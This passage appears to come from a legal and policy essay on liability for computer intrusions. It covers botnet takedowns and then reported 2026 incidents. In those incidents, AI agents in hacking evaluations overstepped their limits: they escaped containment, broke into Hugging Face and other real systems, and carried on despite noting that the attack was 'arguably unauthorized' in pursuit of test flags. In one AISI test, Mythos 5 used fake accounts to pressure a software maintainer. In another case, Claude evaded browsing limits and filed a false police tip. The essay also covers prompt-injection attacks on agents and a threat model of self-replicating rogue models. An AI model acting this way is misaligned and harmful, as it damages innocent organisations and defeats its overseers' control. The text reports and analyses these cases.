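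None of these prosecutions rested on the code alone. Writing dangerous software is not enough for a conviction, and makers have been liable when they knew of or intended its criminal use. How much knowledge is enough remains uncertain. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that someone who actively takes part in a crime, knowing in advance what it involves, has the intent needed for aiding and abetting. It expressly left open the case of a gun dealer who sells to a known criminal without caring what happens next. In 2025 it unanimously rejected Mexico's lawsuit against American gun makers, partly because knowing that some dealers sold to traffickers did not amount to helping them. A software maker with a general suspicion that some customers are criminals could rely on that ruling. It would have helped Huddleston much less, because he had looked for customers on hacker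 forums.

British law is stricter with suppliers. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, it is an offence to make a tool intending that someone use it for hacking, or to supply one believing that such use is likely. A British court could therefore convict a seller who expected the crime but did not want it.

The malware maker in the hospital case could be guilty in either country if the advertisement promised control of strangers' routers. If the maker had instead published the program for security testing and the botnet operator had downloaded it, a conviction would be unlikely. The router's manufacturer is even less likely to be convicted because, although it may have known about the flaw, it did not sell the router to help anyone break in.

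## Cleaning infected machines instead of charging people

Convicting the botnet operator would not remove the malware from the family's router. The router would keep contacting its control server, and anyone who took over that server could use the router again. Authorities therefore often act against the botnet itself, especially when they can't arrest anyone. These operations, called takedowns, cut a botnet off from its operator or remove its malware.

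### How a takedown works

A full takedown has six steps, although many operations skip some of them.

1. Investigators map the botnet. They run the malware on a test machine to learn which servers and domains it contacts, which backups it tries when those fail, and which commands it obeys. A backup they miss can undo the whole operation. Maurushat warned that several hundred internet providers in different countries might have to disconnect a botnet's control points at the same moment.
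2. They ask a court for permission. Anyone else who sends commands to strangers' computers risks committing the offence of which lawyers accused the BBC. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised police work.
3. They seize the domains or servers, if possible on the same day in every country involved.
4. They redirect the infected machines to a server of their own, called a sinkhole. The machines keep asking for orders but get no harmful ones, and the sinkhole records their internet addresses.
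5. They remove the malware, either with a command it already obeys or with a small program that uninstalls it.
6. They tell the owners. A sinkhole collects addresses rather than names, so the authorities usually ask internet providers to pass on the warning. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation that tracks infected machines, often helps.

An operation that ends with the sinkhole protects the hospital from the family's router but leaves the malware on it.

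Sality was harder to redirect because it was a peer-to-peer botnet, in which each infected machine kept a list of others. On 31 August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike exploited those lists, tricking the machines into permanently cutting their links to one another, according to *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026). The authorities seized Sality's domains but named no suspect.

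Kapko put the number of infected devices at more than 11 million. This is probably far too high, because CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* gives that figure as the number of internet addresses linked to Sality over its lifetime. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* reports just over 15,000 infected machines to which the botnet operator could send malware.

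### From asking owners to telling them afterwards

US authorities first sent commands to computers infected by a botnet in April 2011. The botnet, Coreflood, recorded keystrokes and took over online banking sessions, and it had infected more than two million computers in about a decade. The government sued 13 unnamed defendants and seized five control servers and 29 domains, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. It also obtained a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can issue before hearing the other side. The order allowed the government to respond to infected computers in the United States with a command to stop running Coreflood, though owners could opt out.

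The command stopped Coreflood only until the computer restarted, when the malware would run and request instructions again. But Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus companies had time to update their software to detect it.

Within ten days, the daily signals from infected American computers fell by nearly 90 percent, according to the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). Signals from infected computers abroad fell by more than 75 percent, although those computers received no stop command and the FBI's warnings had probably reached fewer of their owners. Seizing the servers may therefore account for most of the decline. The signals are also only a rough count of infected computers, because a computer that restarted several times a day sent several signals.

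After a warning from the FBI, one hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. The stop command was already suppressing the malware, so staff could repair the damage without first having to stop a data leak.

The FBI planned to delete Coreflood only from the computers of identified victims who agreed in writing. Krebs on Security's *FBI Scrubbed 19,000 PCs Snared By Coreflood Botnet* (2011) reported that the FBI had cleaned about 19,000 PCs by June. That was a small share of the hundreds of thousands in the botnet.

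Search warrants used to be a poor fit for botnets because, with few exceptions, a federal magistrate judge could authorise searches only in the judge's own district. A large botnet might have victims in all 94 districts, and the Justice Department called applying to 94 courts "impossible as a practical matter", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures*. In investigations of criminal damage to computers under the CFAA, an amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure now lets one judge approve a remote search of affected machines in five or more districts.

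The amendment also covers computers whose location has been hidden by technical means. In 2013, a Texas judge refused a warrant for such a computer, partly because its district was unknown. Coppage explains in *The New Rule 41* that two members of Congress introduced bills to block the amendment, but it took effect on 1 December 2016.

By 2021 the FBI was deleting malware without asking the owners first. Hackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, which many organisations use to run their own email, to install web shells, scripts that let an outsider control a server. Many owners removed them, but hundreds remained in the United States at the end of March. With a court's permission, the FBI sent a command through each of one hacking group's remaining web shells to delete only that file. The Justice Department said the FBI did not repair the flaws or look for other malware. The FBI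 tried to notify the owners by email afterwards. An official described the operation as using all the department's legal tools, "not just prosecutions".

The Qakbot takedown of August 2023 was much larger. Qakbot spread through spam and gave ransomware gangs a way into companies. The FBI got into its control system and found more than 700,000 apparently infected computers, about 200,000 of them in the United States. According to the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the FBI redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which sent the machines a command to download an uninstaller. The authorities also seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

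Prosecutors did not make public any criminal charge against Qakbot's alleged leader until May 2025, when they unsealed an indictment of Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian believed to be in Russia. According to the Justice Department's *Russian National and Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted*, the indictment alleges that he and his partners changed their methods after losing the botnet, flooding companies with spam and tricking employees into giving them access as recently as January 2025. The takedown freed hundreds of thousands of machines but, if the indictment is right, did not stop the group's attacks.

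### The operations of 2025 and 2026

Recent operations differ mainly in what the authorities could seize and how far they could reach into the machines.

| Operation | What the authorities and their partners used | What happened to the machines |
|---|---|---|
| PlugX, announced January 2025 | A delete command that the malware obeyed | Malware removed from about 4,258 US computers and networks |
| Masquerade, April 2026 | Commands to hijacked home and office routers | Settings reset on thousands of routers |
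| NetNut, July 2026 | Hundreds of domains, and Google's control over accounts and apps | Warnings to Android users; infected apps disabled |
| Sality, August 2026 | The machines' lists of one another, plus domains | Cut off from the botnet operator; providers asked to help with removal |
| Gootloader, November 2026 | Domains and infected servers | Malware removed from over 100 servers |

A Chinese state-backed group used spyware called PlugX. The French security company Sekoia paid seven dollars to take over an abandoned address that had controlled the malware, and found that it could send the malware a command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure that it didn't affect anything else on a computer or collect the computer's contents. To use it, the FBI needed nine successive warrants between August 2024 and January 2025, according to the Justice Department.

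Operation Masquerade is the closest match to the family's case. The Justice Department said a Russian military intelligence unit had hijacked home and small-office routers and changed the settings that control where a router looks up website addresses. This let the unit collect passwords. The FBI sent the routers in the United States commands that gathered evidence and reset those settings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Thwarts DNS Hijacking Network Controlled by Russian APT28 Hackers*. iTnews reported in *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* that the owners did not know beforehand.

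Google could do things to NetNut that the FBI could not. It closed the Google accounts that NetNut used to control its malware, and its Play Protect software warned Android users and disabled the infected apps (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*). But many cheap television boxes don't run Play Protect, so their owners would not have received this help. The sales website netnut.io also stayed online for a while after the FBI seized netnut.com.

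According to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), Gootloader infected at least 25,000 computers from 2018 onwards, and ransomware gangs used it against at least 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million. Its takedown was part of a European-led action against 235 servers and 257 domains.

Some takedowns lead to an arrest. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the authorities seized Kimwolf's domains and servers in March 2026, two months before the arrest in Canada.

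### Microsoft's civil suits

A company can obtain some of the same orders without a prosecutor. In February 2010 Microsoft sued 27 unnamed people over the Waledac botnet, and a federal court in Virginia ordered the company that ran the .com registry to cut off 277 domains. A year later, Microsoft won an order against the Rustock spam botnet, and US marshals went with its staff to hosting companies to seize the servers. Microsoft based these cases partly on the CFAA, which allows victims to sue, and partly on the misuse of its trademarks in spam. Microsoft said it shared what it learned from both operations to help with the Coreflood takedown.

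These suits are fast because the defendants are anonymous and almost never appear in court to object, whereas an AI company facing a request for a court order would appear with lawyers. When the defendants are absent, there may be nobody in court who can point out a mistake. In June 2014 a court let Microsoft take over 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service gave home computers a fixed web address. Criminals were using some of those addresses, but Microsoft's filtering failed and many innocent customers lost their connections too. Microsoft returned the domains within days and later accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

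In May 2025, Microsoft used a civil court order to seize or block about 2,300 domains behind Lumma, a program that steals passwords. Microsoft had found Lumma on more than 394,000 Windows computers in two months. The security company Trend Micro reported that the number of accounts Lumma targeted had returned to near its usual level by July.

### What the measurements show

One reason to involve internet providers is that infections are concentrated on relatively few networks. In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (2010), Michel van Eeten and colleagues found infected machines by collecting mail from a spam trap, a set of email addresses that exist only to receive spam, and matching the senders' internet addresses to providers. Fifty providers accounted for about half of the infected machines worldwide, and most of these machines were on the networks of well-known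 companies. Providers of similar size had very different numbers of infections, which suggests that a provider's practices affect how many of its customers' machines are infected. The method misses infected machines that send no spam, such as a router that only relays traffic.

National clean-up campaigns, which help owners of infected computers through websites and telephone lines, look less promising. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten tested them in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) with sinkhole data on Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of Windows computers. Defenders had taken control of its domains six years earlier and its makers had abandoned it, yet nearly a million machines were still infected. The researchers compared how quickly infections declined in different countries and found no visible effect from the campaigns. Differences in technological development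 and use of unlicensed software explained much more of the variation between countries.

Conficker may be an unfairly hard test of cleanup, because once it was harmless, providers had little reason to spend money telling customers about it. But the same thing could happen with Sality, whose victims are infected with malware that is no longer much use to anyone.

Quarantine is the cleanup method with the best evidence. A provider puts an infected customer's connection in a "walled garden", where the browser shows only a warning, instructions and a few permitted sites. Chandler had suggested quarantining infected computers years before *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019) tested the method. That paper, by Orçun Çetin and colleagues, studied 220 customers with Mirai-infected devices at one medium-sized provider. It included a randomised trial in which some customers were quarantined,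 some received only an email and some were not notified.

Within 14 days, 92 percent of the quarantined customers were free of the infection. Customers warned by email did no measurably better than those who received no warning. Between 58 and 74 percent of infections disappeared even among unwarned customers, probably in part because restarting a device removes Mirai, so quarantine achieved less than the 92 percent suggests, though still a good deal. Only 5 percent of the customers who had got rid of Mirai were reinfected in the next five months. Many got rid of it despite misunderstanding the problem. Some, for example, ran antivirus software on a computer when the infected device was a camera.

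If the email result holds for other providers, takedowns that end with a notice may do little to get infected machines cleaned. In that case, the family would probably ignore an email about its router, but it would notice if its internet connection stopped working. However, providers have to pay for the support calls that follow a disconnection.

Criminal services can return quickly after police seize them. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Anh Vu and colleagues, 2025) examines two waves of police seizures, in December 2022 and May 2023, of websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second came back, typically within two. The returning sites lost 80 to 90 percent of their visitors. The first wave cut the number of attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, but for six weeks at most,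 and the second wave made little difference.

Those sites are shopfronts, which are easier to rebuild than a network of infected devices, but botnets come back too. The Russian unit that controlled the routers in Operation Masquerade had lost a network of hundreds of routers to a Justice Department operation in January 2024, and two years later it had thousands. In November 2026, European authorities took down servers of the password stealer StealC for the second time (Greig, 2026, *DOJ*).

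A short interruption can still be worthwhile. Six weeks with fewer attacks means fewer victims, and each time the criminals rebuild, they spend money and may expose themselves to investigators. An interruption is a weak substitute for an arrest, but in most of these cases an arrest was not possible.

### Entering innocent people's computers

The people whose machines the FBI enters have done nothing wrong, and most learn of the entry only later, if at all. Krebs on Security reported at the time that the Electronic Frontier Foundation called the Coreflood order "an extremely sketchy action to take".

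The legal version of this objection concerns the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched. CDT (2016), a digital-rights group, argued that the new Rule 41 violated this requirement and that one remote search could affect many innocent people. It also objected that investigators could search computers abroad without using mutual legal assistance. The Congressional Research Service cites other critics who feared that badly written police software could destroy data or spread. They also pointed out that a judge hears only the government's side, often on technical questions that few judges can check.

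Defenders of the rule reply that it changed only which judge can issue a warrant. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, explained that investigators still need probable cause and a neutral magistrate's approval. The committee that drafted the rule left the constitutional questions for courts to decide case by case.

The FBI's narrow commands address the fear of damage better than the objection about consent. The Exchange command deleted one file at an exact location, and the Qakbot operation did not touch owners' own files. The official announcements of the Exchange, Qakbot and PlugX operations mention no harm to any owner's computer. That is limited evidence, though, because the Justice Department is not a neutral source and a family whose router failed would be unlikely to suspect the FBI.

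Case-by-case review also works poorly if no one brings a case. An owner who learns from an email that the FBI has deleted some malware has little reason to sue, and the hackers won't come to court to object. Owners abroad have even less protection. The FBI's servers also sent the Qakbot uninstaller to computers outside the United States, and if any were in countries that took no part in the operation, no local court had approved the removal.

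Asking owners first would respect them more, but Coreflood showed that it is slow. A reasonable compromise would let the authorities stop or delete malware without consent when the command is narrow and tested, but require permission for anything that changes how the owner's device works. Operation Masquerade came close to needing permission under this rule because it reset the routers' settings, though it probably restored what the owners had originally wanted.

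### What a takedown depends on

Each of these operations needed a control point through which defenders could influence the whole botnet. For Coreflood it was a set of servers and domains, for PlugX a single address, and for Sality the machines' lists of one another. An AI agent that runs on its developer's servers has an obvious control point, because the developer can shut it off. Malware that carried its own AI model and had no human in control might not have one.

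Someone must also be able to reach the machines. The FBI can do this while the malware still accepts commands, an internet provider can through the customer's connection, and a manufacturer can through updates. The family's router no longer gets updates, so the flaw that let the malware in would remain even if the FBI deleted the malware. The provider could disconnect the router, but someone would still have to persuade the family to buy a new one.

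## The AI intrusions disclosed in 2026

The agents behind the AI intrusions of 2026 ran on systems that well-known organisations or their partners controlled, so somebody could stop them as soon as anyone noticed the intrusion. OpenAI took nine days to notice, and Anthropic, in one case, took about seven months. Meta and Google also disclosed intrusions, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's are especially useful to compare with botnets because both companies published dated accounts of what their agents did and what their staff had seen beforehand.

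The most serious cases began in tests of AI models' hacking ability. To find out what a criminal could do with a model, a tester asks it to break into a practice target, often to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The tester turns off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because otherwise the result would understate what the model can do. Such a test is safe only if the model can't reach anyone else's computers.

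### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use in a safeguarded form, and a very persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage. Neither model had direct internet access, but both could install software through an internal package service that was connected to the internet.

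Agents had been misusing that service since May, first to leave notes for one another and then to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several signs of trouble.

| Date | What staff or monitoring tools saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the shared notes, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | One team knew, but the leaders who handled the July outage apparently did not know about the notes |
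| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An outage of the package service, then evidence that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials connected with the package service | Began stopping the test and investigating |

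The early signs were easy to underrate because a hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking. But by 5 July, staff had evidence that a shared system, which was not the agents' target, had been taken over. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had regained internet access through a previously unknown flaw.

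They were looking for the answers to the test and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. They got in by using login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and exploiting flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the servers that process its datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories, collected credentials for internal services and copied some private data, including a large file from a user's account. Some of that data ended up in public datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported finding no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on.

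OpenAI had asked the agents to attack a practice target, not Hugging Face, and some of them recognised the difference. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and then continued, "Yet goal solution." Another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and a third responded by posting "GO" and setting a six-minute deadline. The break-in did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the right flag, but they had read about a public version of the test that also checked how a model had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

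Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through monitoring software that uses AI to sort real threats from routine alerts. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose they were or which model they used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

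OpenAI's own alert on 19 July concerned an attack by agents on its research network. The intrusion at Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

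A week later it added that agents had used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two.

### Where the accounts differ

Published accounts differ slightly on how long the Hugging Face intrusion lasted. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, says it lasted roughly two and a half days, which fits OpenAI's dates of 11 to 13 July. Fortune (2026) used later information from Hugging Face to date the attack from 9 to 13 July. The longer period probably includes the agents' preparations.

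Hugging Face first counted more than 17,000 recorded events, though it mentioned "tens of thousands of automated actions" in the same announcement. It later reported 17,600 actions, most of which failed. California says hundreds of agents took part. None of these numbers measures the harm well, because thousands of failed attempts may do less damage than one stolen password.

The California Attorney General and OpenAI also disagree about who discovered what. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI credits its security team, which, according to its chronology, found the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network but needed information from Hugging Face to confirm the connection with the break-in there.

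California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents, and that its agents attacked foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. The 80 incidents may include some that were not break-ins, such as an agent reaching the internet and doing nothing there. In July, OpenAI said in its public updates on the Hugging Face intrusion that it had found nothing else as severe, although agents had entered a few outside accounts during other tests.

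### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three intrusions in 141,006 test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. In August it found a fourth intrusion, from January, in a set of records that the first search had missed.

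All four intrusions happened in tests built by the same outside partner, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

| Model | How it reached a real victim | What it took or damaged | How it treated signs that the target was real |
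|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Took stored passwords, viewed personal data and changed account settings | Mostly treated the systems as permitted targets |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | Took credentials and downloaded user data in bulk; deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
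| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Took a security company's credentials and used them to enter its database | Kept describing the internet as a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets when it couldn't reach the practice one | Broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

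The details of what the Opus 4.6 version took come from OffSeq, a site that collects security reports, and are less certain than the rest.

None of the victims alerted Anthropic. The two organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything, although the earliest of the first three intrusions dated from April. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records of its models' work. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further case of similar severity.

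Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. But Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the setup of the test environment. For most tests it had checked only a sample of the records, and only afterwards. It had also seen milder versions of the same behaviour. For example, an earlier model had recklessly searched for users' credentials, which Anthropic had described in the report it published with that model.

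In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were mainly operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from different points in the recorded test and given it clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged a greater risk of harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, became significantly less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that it had no permission.

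Anthropic called the behaviour "recklessness", but legal recklessness would depend on what its staff knew. Although an experiment on Mythos 5 cannot show what they knew in the spring, it does affect what they know now. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models still took seriously harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Simulations may be a poor guide to real behaviour, but Anthropic would find it hard to describe a similar break-in as unforeseeable.

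### The British test and the false murder tip

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in July. Its staff had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. They had deliberately given the agents internet access, which was their normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions against real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

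In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) identified the incident itself, published a report on 4 August, and said the attempt caused no real-world harm. The total in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. AISI deployed these models but had not developed them, and it knew more about the open connection than Anthropic had known in its own tests.

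On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a set of less serious actions on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. The company said the effects were minimal. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations, partly at their request. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes how the incidents led the White House to require reporting.

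In the best-known of these cases, an AI model sent police a false tip without breaking into any system. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July it opened a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police form there to report seeing someone who matched the suspect's description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

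An Anthropic AI model sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it, but the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring works. The form the model used was open to the public, so a law against unauthorised access would be a poor fit for the false tip, even though the tip could have wasted murder investigators' time.

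### How an AI company differs from the owner of an infected router

Like the family in the hospital case, who did not know that a stranger was using their router, OpenAI and Anthropic did not know that their agents were inside other organisations' systems. OpenAI was also a victim, because its agents gained administrator control of part of its own research network. The OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's evidence was a clue much like the family's address in the hospital's log. Until OpenAI came forward, the name could have belonged to another hijacked machine.

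Unlike the family, whose router a stranger had infected, OpenAI and Anthropic set their agents to work themselves. They had trained the models, chosen to test them without the usual safeguards and told them to hack something. But unlike a botnet operator, they had not chosen the real victims, and they gained nothing from the break-ins.

They had also received different amounts of warning. The family had none until its internet provider wrote. Anthropic had seen signs of reckless behaviour in its models but had received no alert about these tests. OpenAI had three warnings in about six weeks, and the last showed that its containment had failed. On 7 July OpenAI was in a similar position to the family after the provider's letter, except that it had acted on the warning and wrongly believed it had done enough. The attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened, but OpenAI knew much more about the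 risk than an ordinary machine owner does.

Evidence is much easier to find in these cases than in a botnet investigation. In August, Anthropic could reconstruct an intrusion from January because it had kept records of the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI could end the activity without a warrant or a foreign government's help. It blocked the test on 20 July and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July.

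All this depends on the developer checking its records and publishing what it finds. Even Hugging Face, a technology company with its own AI-based monitoring, could not identify the attacker. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, so they had nothing to report to the police, and their cases would have been missing from recorded crime figures. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement, which came five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. If Hugging Face had missed it, Anthropic's victims might still not know about theirs.

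## When the person using an AI agent does not know it is breaking in

OpenAI and Anthropic built the agents that broke into other organisations, and both had detailed records of what the agents did. Most people and businesses that deploy an agent know far less about what it does. A shop that uses an agent to answer customers' emails did not train the model and may never read the agent's logs. If the agent breaks into a computer system, the shop's position is closer to that of the family with the infected router. How close depends on whether a stranger hijacked the agent or the agent went beyond an ordinary request.

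### An agent that takes orders from a stranger

An AI agent receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and can mistake one for the other. Attackers exploit this by hiding an instruction in a web page, document or email that the agent is likely to read. This technique, called indirect prompt injection, requires no password and no access to the agent. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* cites hidden instructions to leak login details, make a $5,000 payment or delete backups, and quotes OpenAI's view that the problem is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'".

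Suppose a billing company has a login to the hospital's records and uses an agent to process invoices. An attacker hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent follows it, using the company's login to send the attacker copies of patient records. The company knew as little about this as the family did about the password guessing. But the company could have prevented the theft more easily, either by giving the agent a login that could not export records or by having an employee approve anything the agent sent outside the company.

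The attacker acted on purpose, but the CFAA is hard to apply because the Supreme Court interpreted unauthorised access narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he had permission to search. The Court compared permission to a gate that is either up or down, and held that the sergeant had not exceeded his authorised access, because his improper motive did not close the gate. Khanna argues that in a prompt injection the attacker never passes through a gate, because it is the agent that does so, using its valid login.

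Another CFAA offence covers intentionally causing damage by sending "a program, information, code, or command." A sentence is surely information, although Khanna questions whether ordinary language counts. Damage is harder to show, because the CFAA defines it as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, and the hospital still has its records after the agent copies them. An instruction to delete the backups would be much easier to prosecute.

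The gap may be smaller than this suggests. Under a general rule of US federal law, a person who wilfully causes an act is as guilty as if they had done it themselves, provided the act would then have been a crime. Prosecutors could argue that the attacker used the agent as a smuggler might use an unsuspecting courier. The basic British offence looks like an even better fit, because it involves causing a computer to perform a function, and an attacker can do that with an English sentence as well as with code.

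None of this helps the hospital if nobody can find the attacker. Khanna therefore proposes that deployers have a duty to take reasonable precautions against prompt injection. He compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website's form. In 2003 the clothing company Guess settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that it had failed to protect customers against such attacks.

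Users can also be compromised when they follow security experts' advice to install updates. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a January 2026 case in which an attacker disguised an instruction to a coding agent as an ordinary problem report. After exploiting further flaws, the attacker got a malicious package into an official update of Cline, a programming assistant. According to a blog post quoted in the article, Cline's users ended up with a second agent that they had never evaluated or agreed to.

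### The gym booking

In Australia, an AI agent broke a gym's booking rules with no attacker involved. Its user, identified in the press only as Andrew, works for a company that sells AI products. He was using Anthropic's Claude with OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model carry out tasks for its user. He wanted a place in a popular class, and the agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

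Andrew was also fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tested this on the person in first place, and "it actually went through", according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. Andrew told the agent to reverse the change, but it couldn't because the software checked permissions when somebody joined a list, so that person would have to rejoin at the back.

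The Next Web places the cancellation before Andrew's question about the waiting list, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and AUSCERT (2026) place it after. The order matters because, if the question came first, Andrew had at least raised the idea of jumping the queue. The security researcher Florian Roth criticised him for this, since the gym offered no legitimate way to do it. But asking whether something is possible is not the same as ordering it, and ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described the removal as something the user "didn't explicitly approve".

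On either version, a hacking charge against Andrew would be weak. If the British offences applied, prosecutors would have to show that he knew the cancellation was unauthorised, and he apparently learned of it only afterwards. He could have prevented it by requiring the agent to ask before changing anything, and the software company could have prevented it with one more permission check. His position on the early bookings is weaker. If he had asked for more of them after learning how the agent got them, he would have been knowingly exploiting a flaw. Instead, he had the agent report the problem to the software company.

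Hayden Delaney, an Australian technology lawyer, told the broadcaster ABC that "only a legal person can be liable at law". He listed the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the vulnerable system as parties who might be liable. He thought existing law might apply to a reckless user, but much would depend on what the user had authorised and what risks anyone could reasonably have anticipated.

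### Malware with nobody in command

Malware that runs itself would have no deployer. In 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, described how this might happen. Criminals could steal a model, or someone could leak it, and copies of it could then earn or steal money, acquire computers, run more copies of themselves and hide from anyone trying to shut them down. METR saw no decisive barrier to future models doing this on a large scale, but it was not describing the models of 2024.

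Parts of the scenario have since appeared separately. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two openly available models could start a working copy of themselves, one in half of the trials and the other in nine out of ten. The researchers had told the models to do this and given them the tools, so the task was much easier than copying themselves onto a stranger's defended server. In August 2025, the security company ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that used an AI model to write its attack scripts as it ran. It turned out to be a prototype from New York University. More recently, agents have run ransomware operations "end to end", according to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*.

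In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts to store data and relay traffic, though nobody had told them to. The models themselves stayed on systems that OpenAI could switch off. If such a model ran on infected machines instead, investigators who traced the commands might find another copy of the model rather than a botnet operator. Following the money might lead them only to rented computing power. The owners of the infected machines would be innocent, but anyone who had released the malware on purpose could still be charged, as Morris was for his worm. But if the malware had escaped from a test or grown out of a harmless task, there might be nobody who intended the break-ins.

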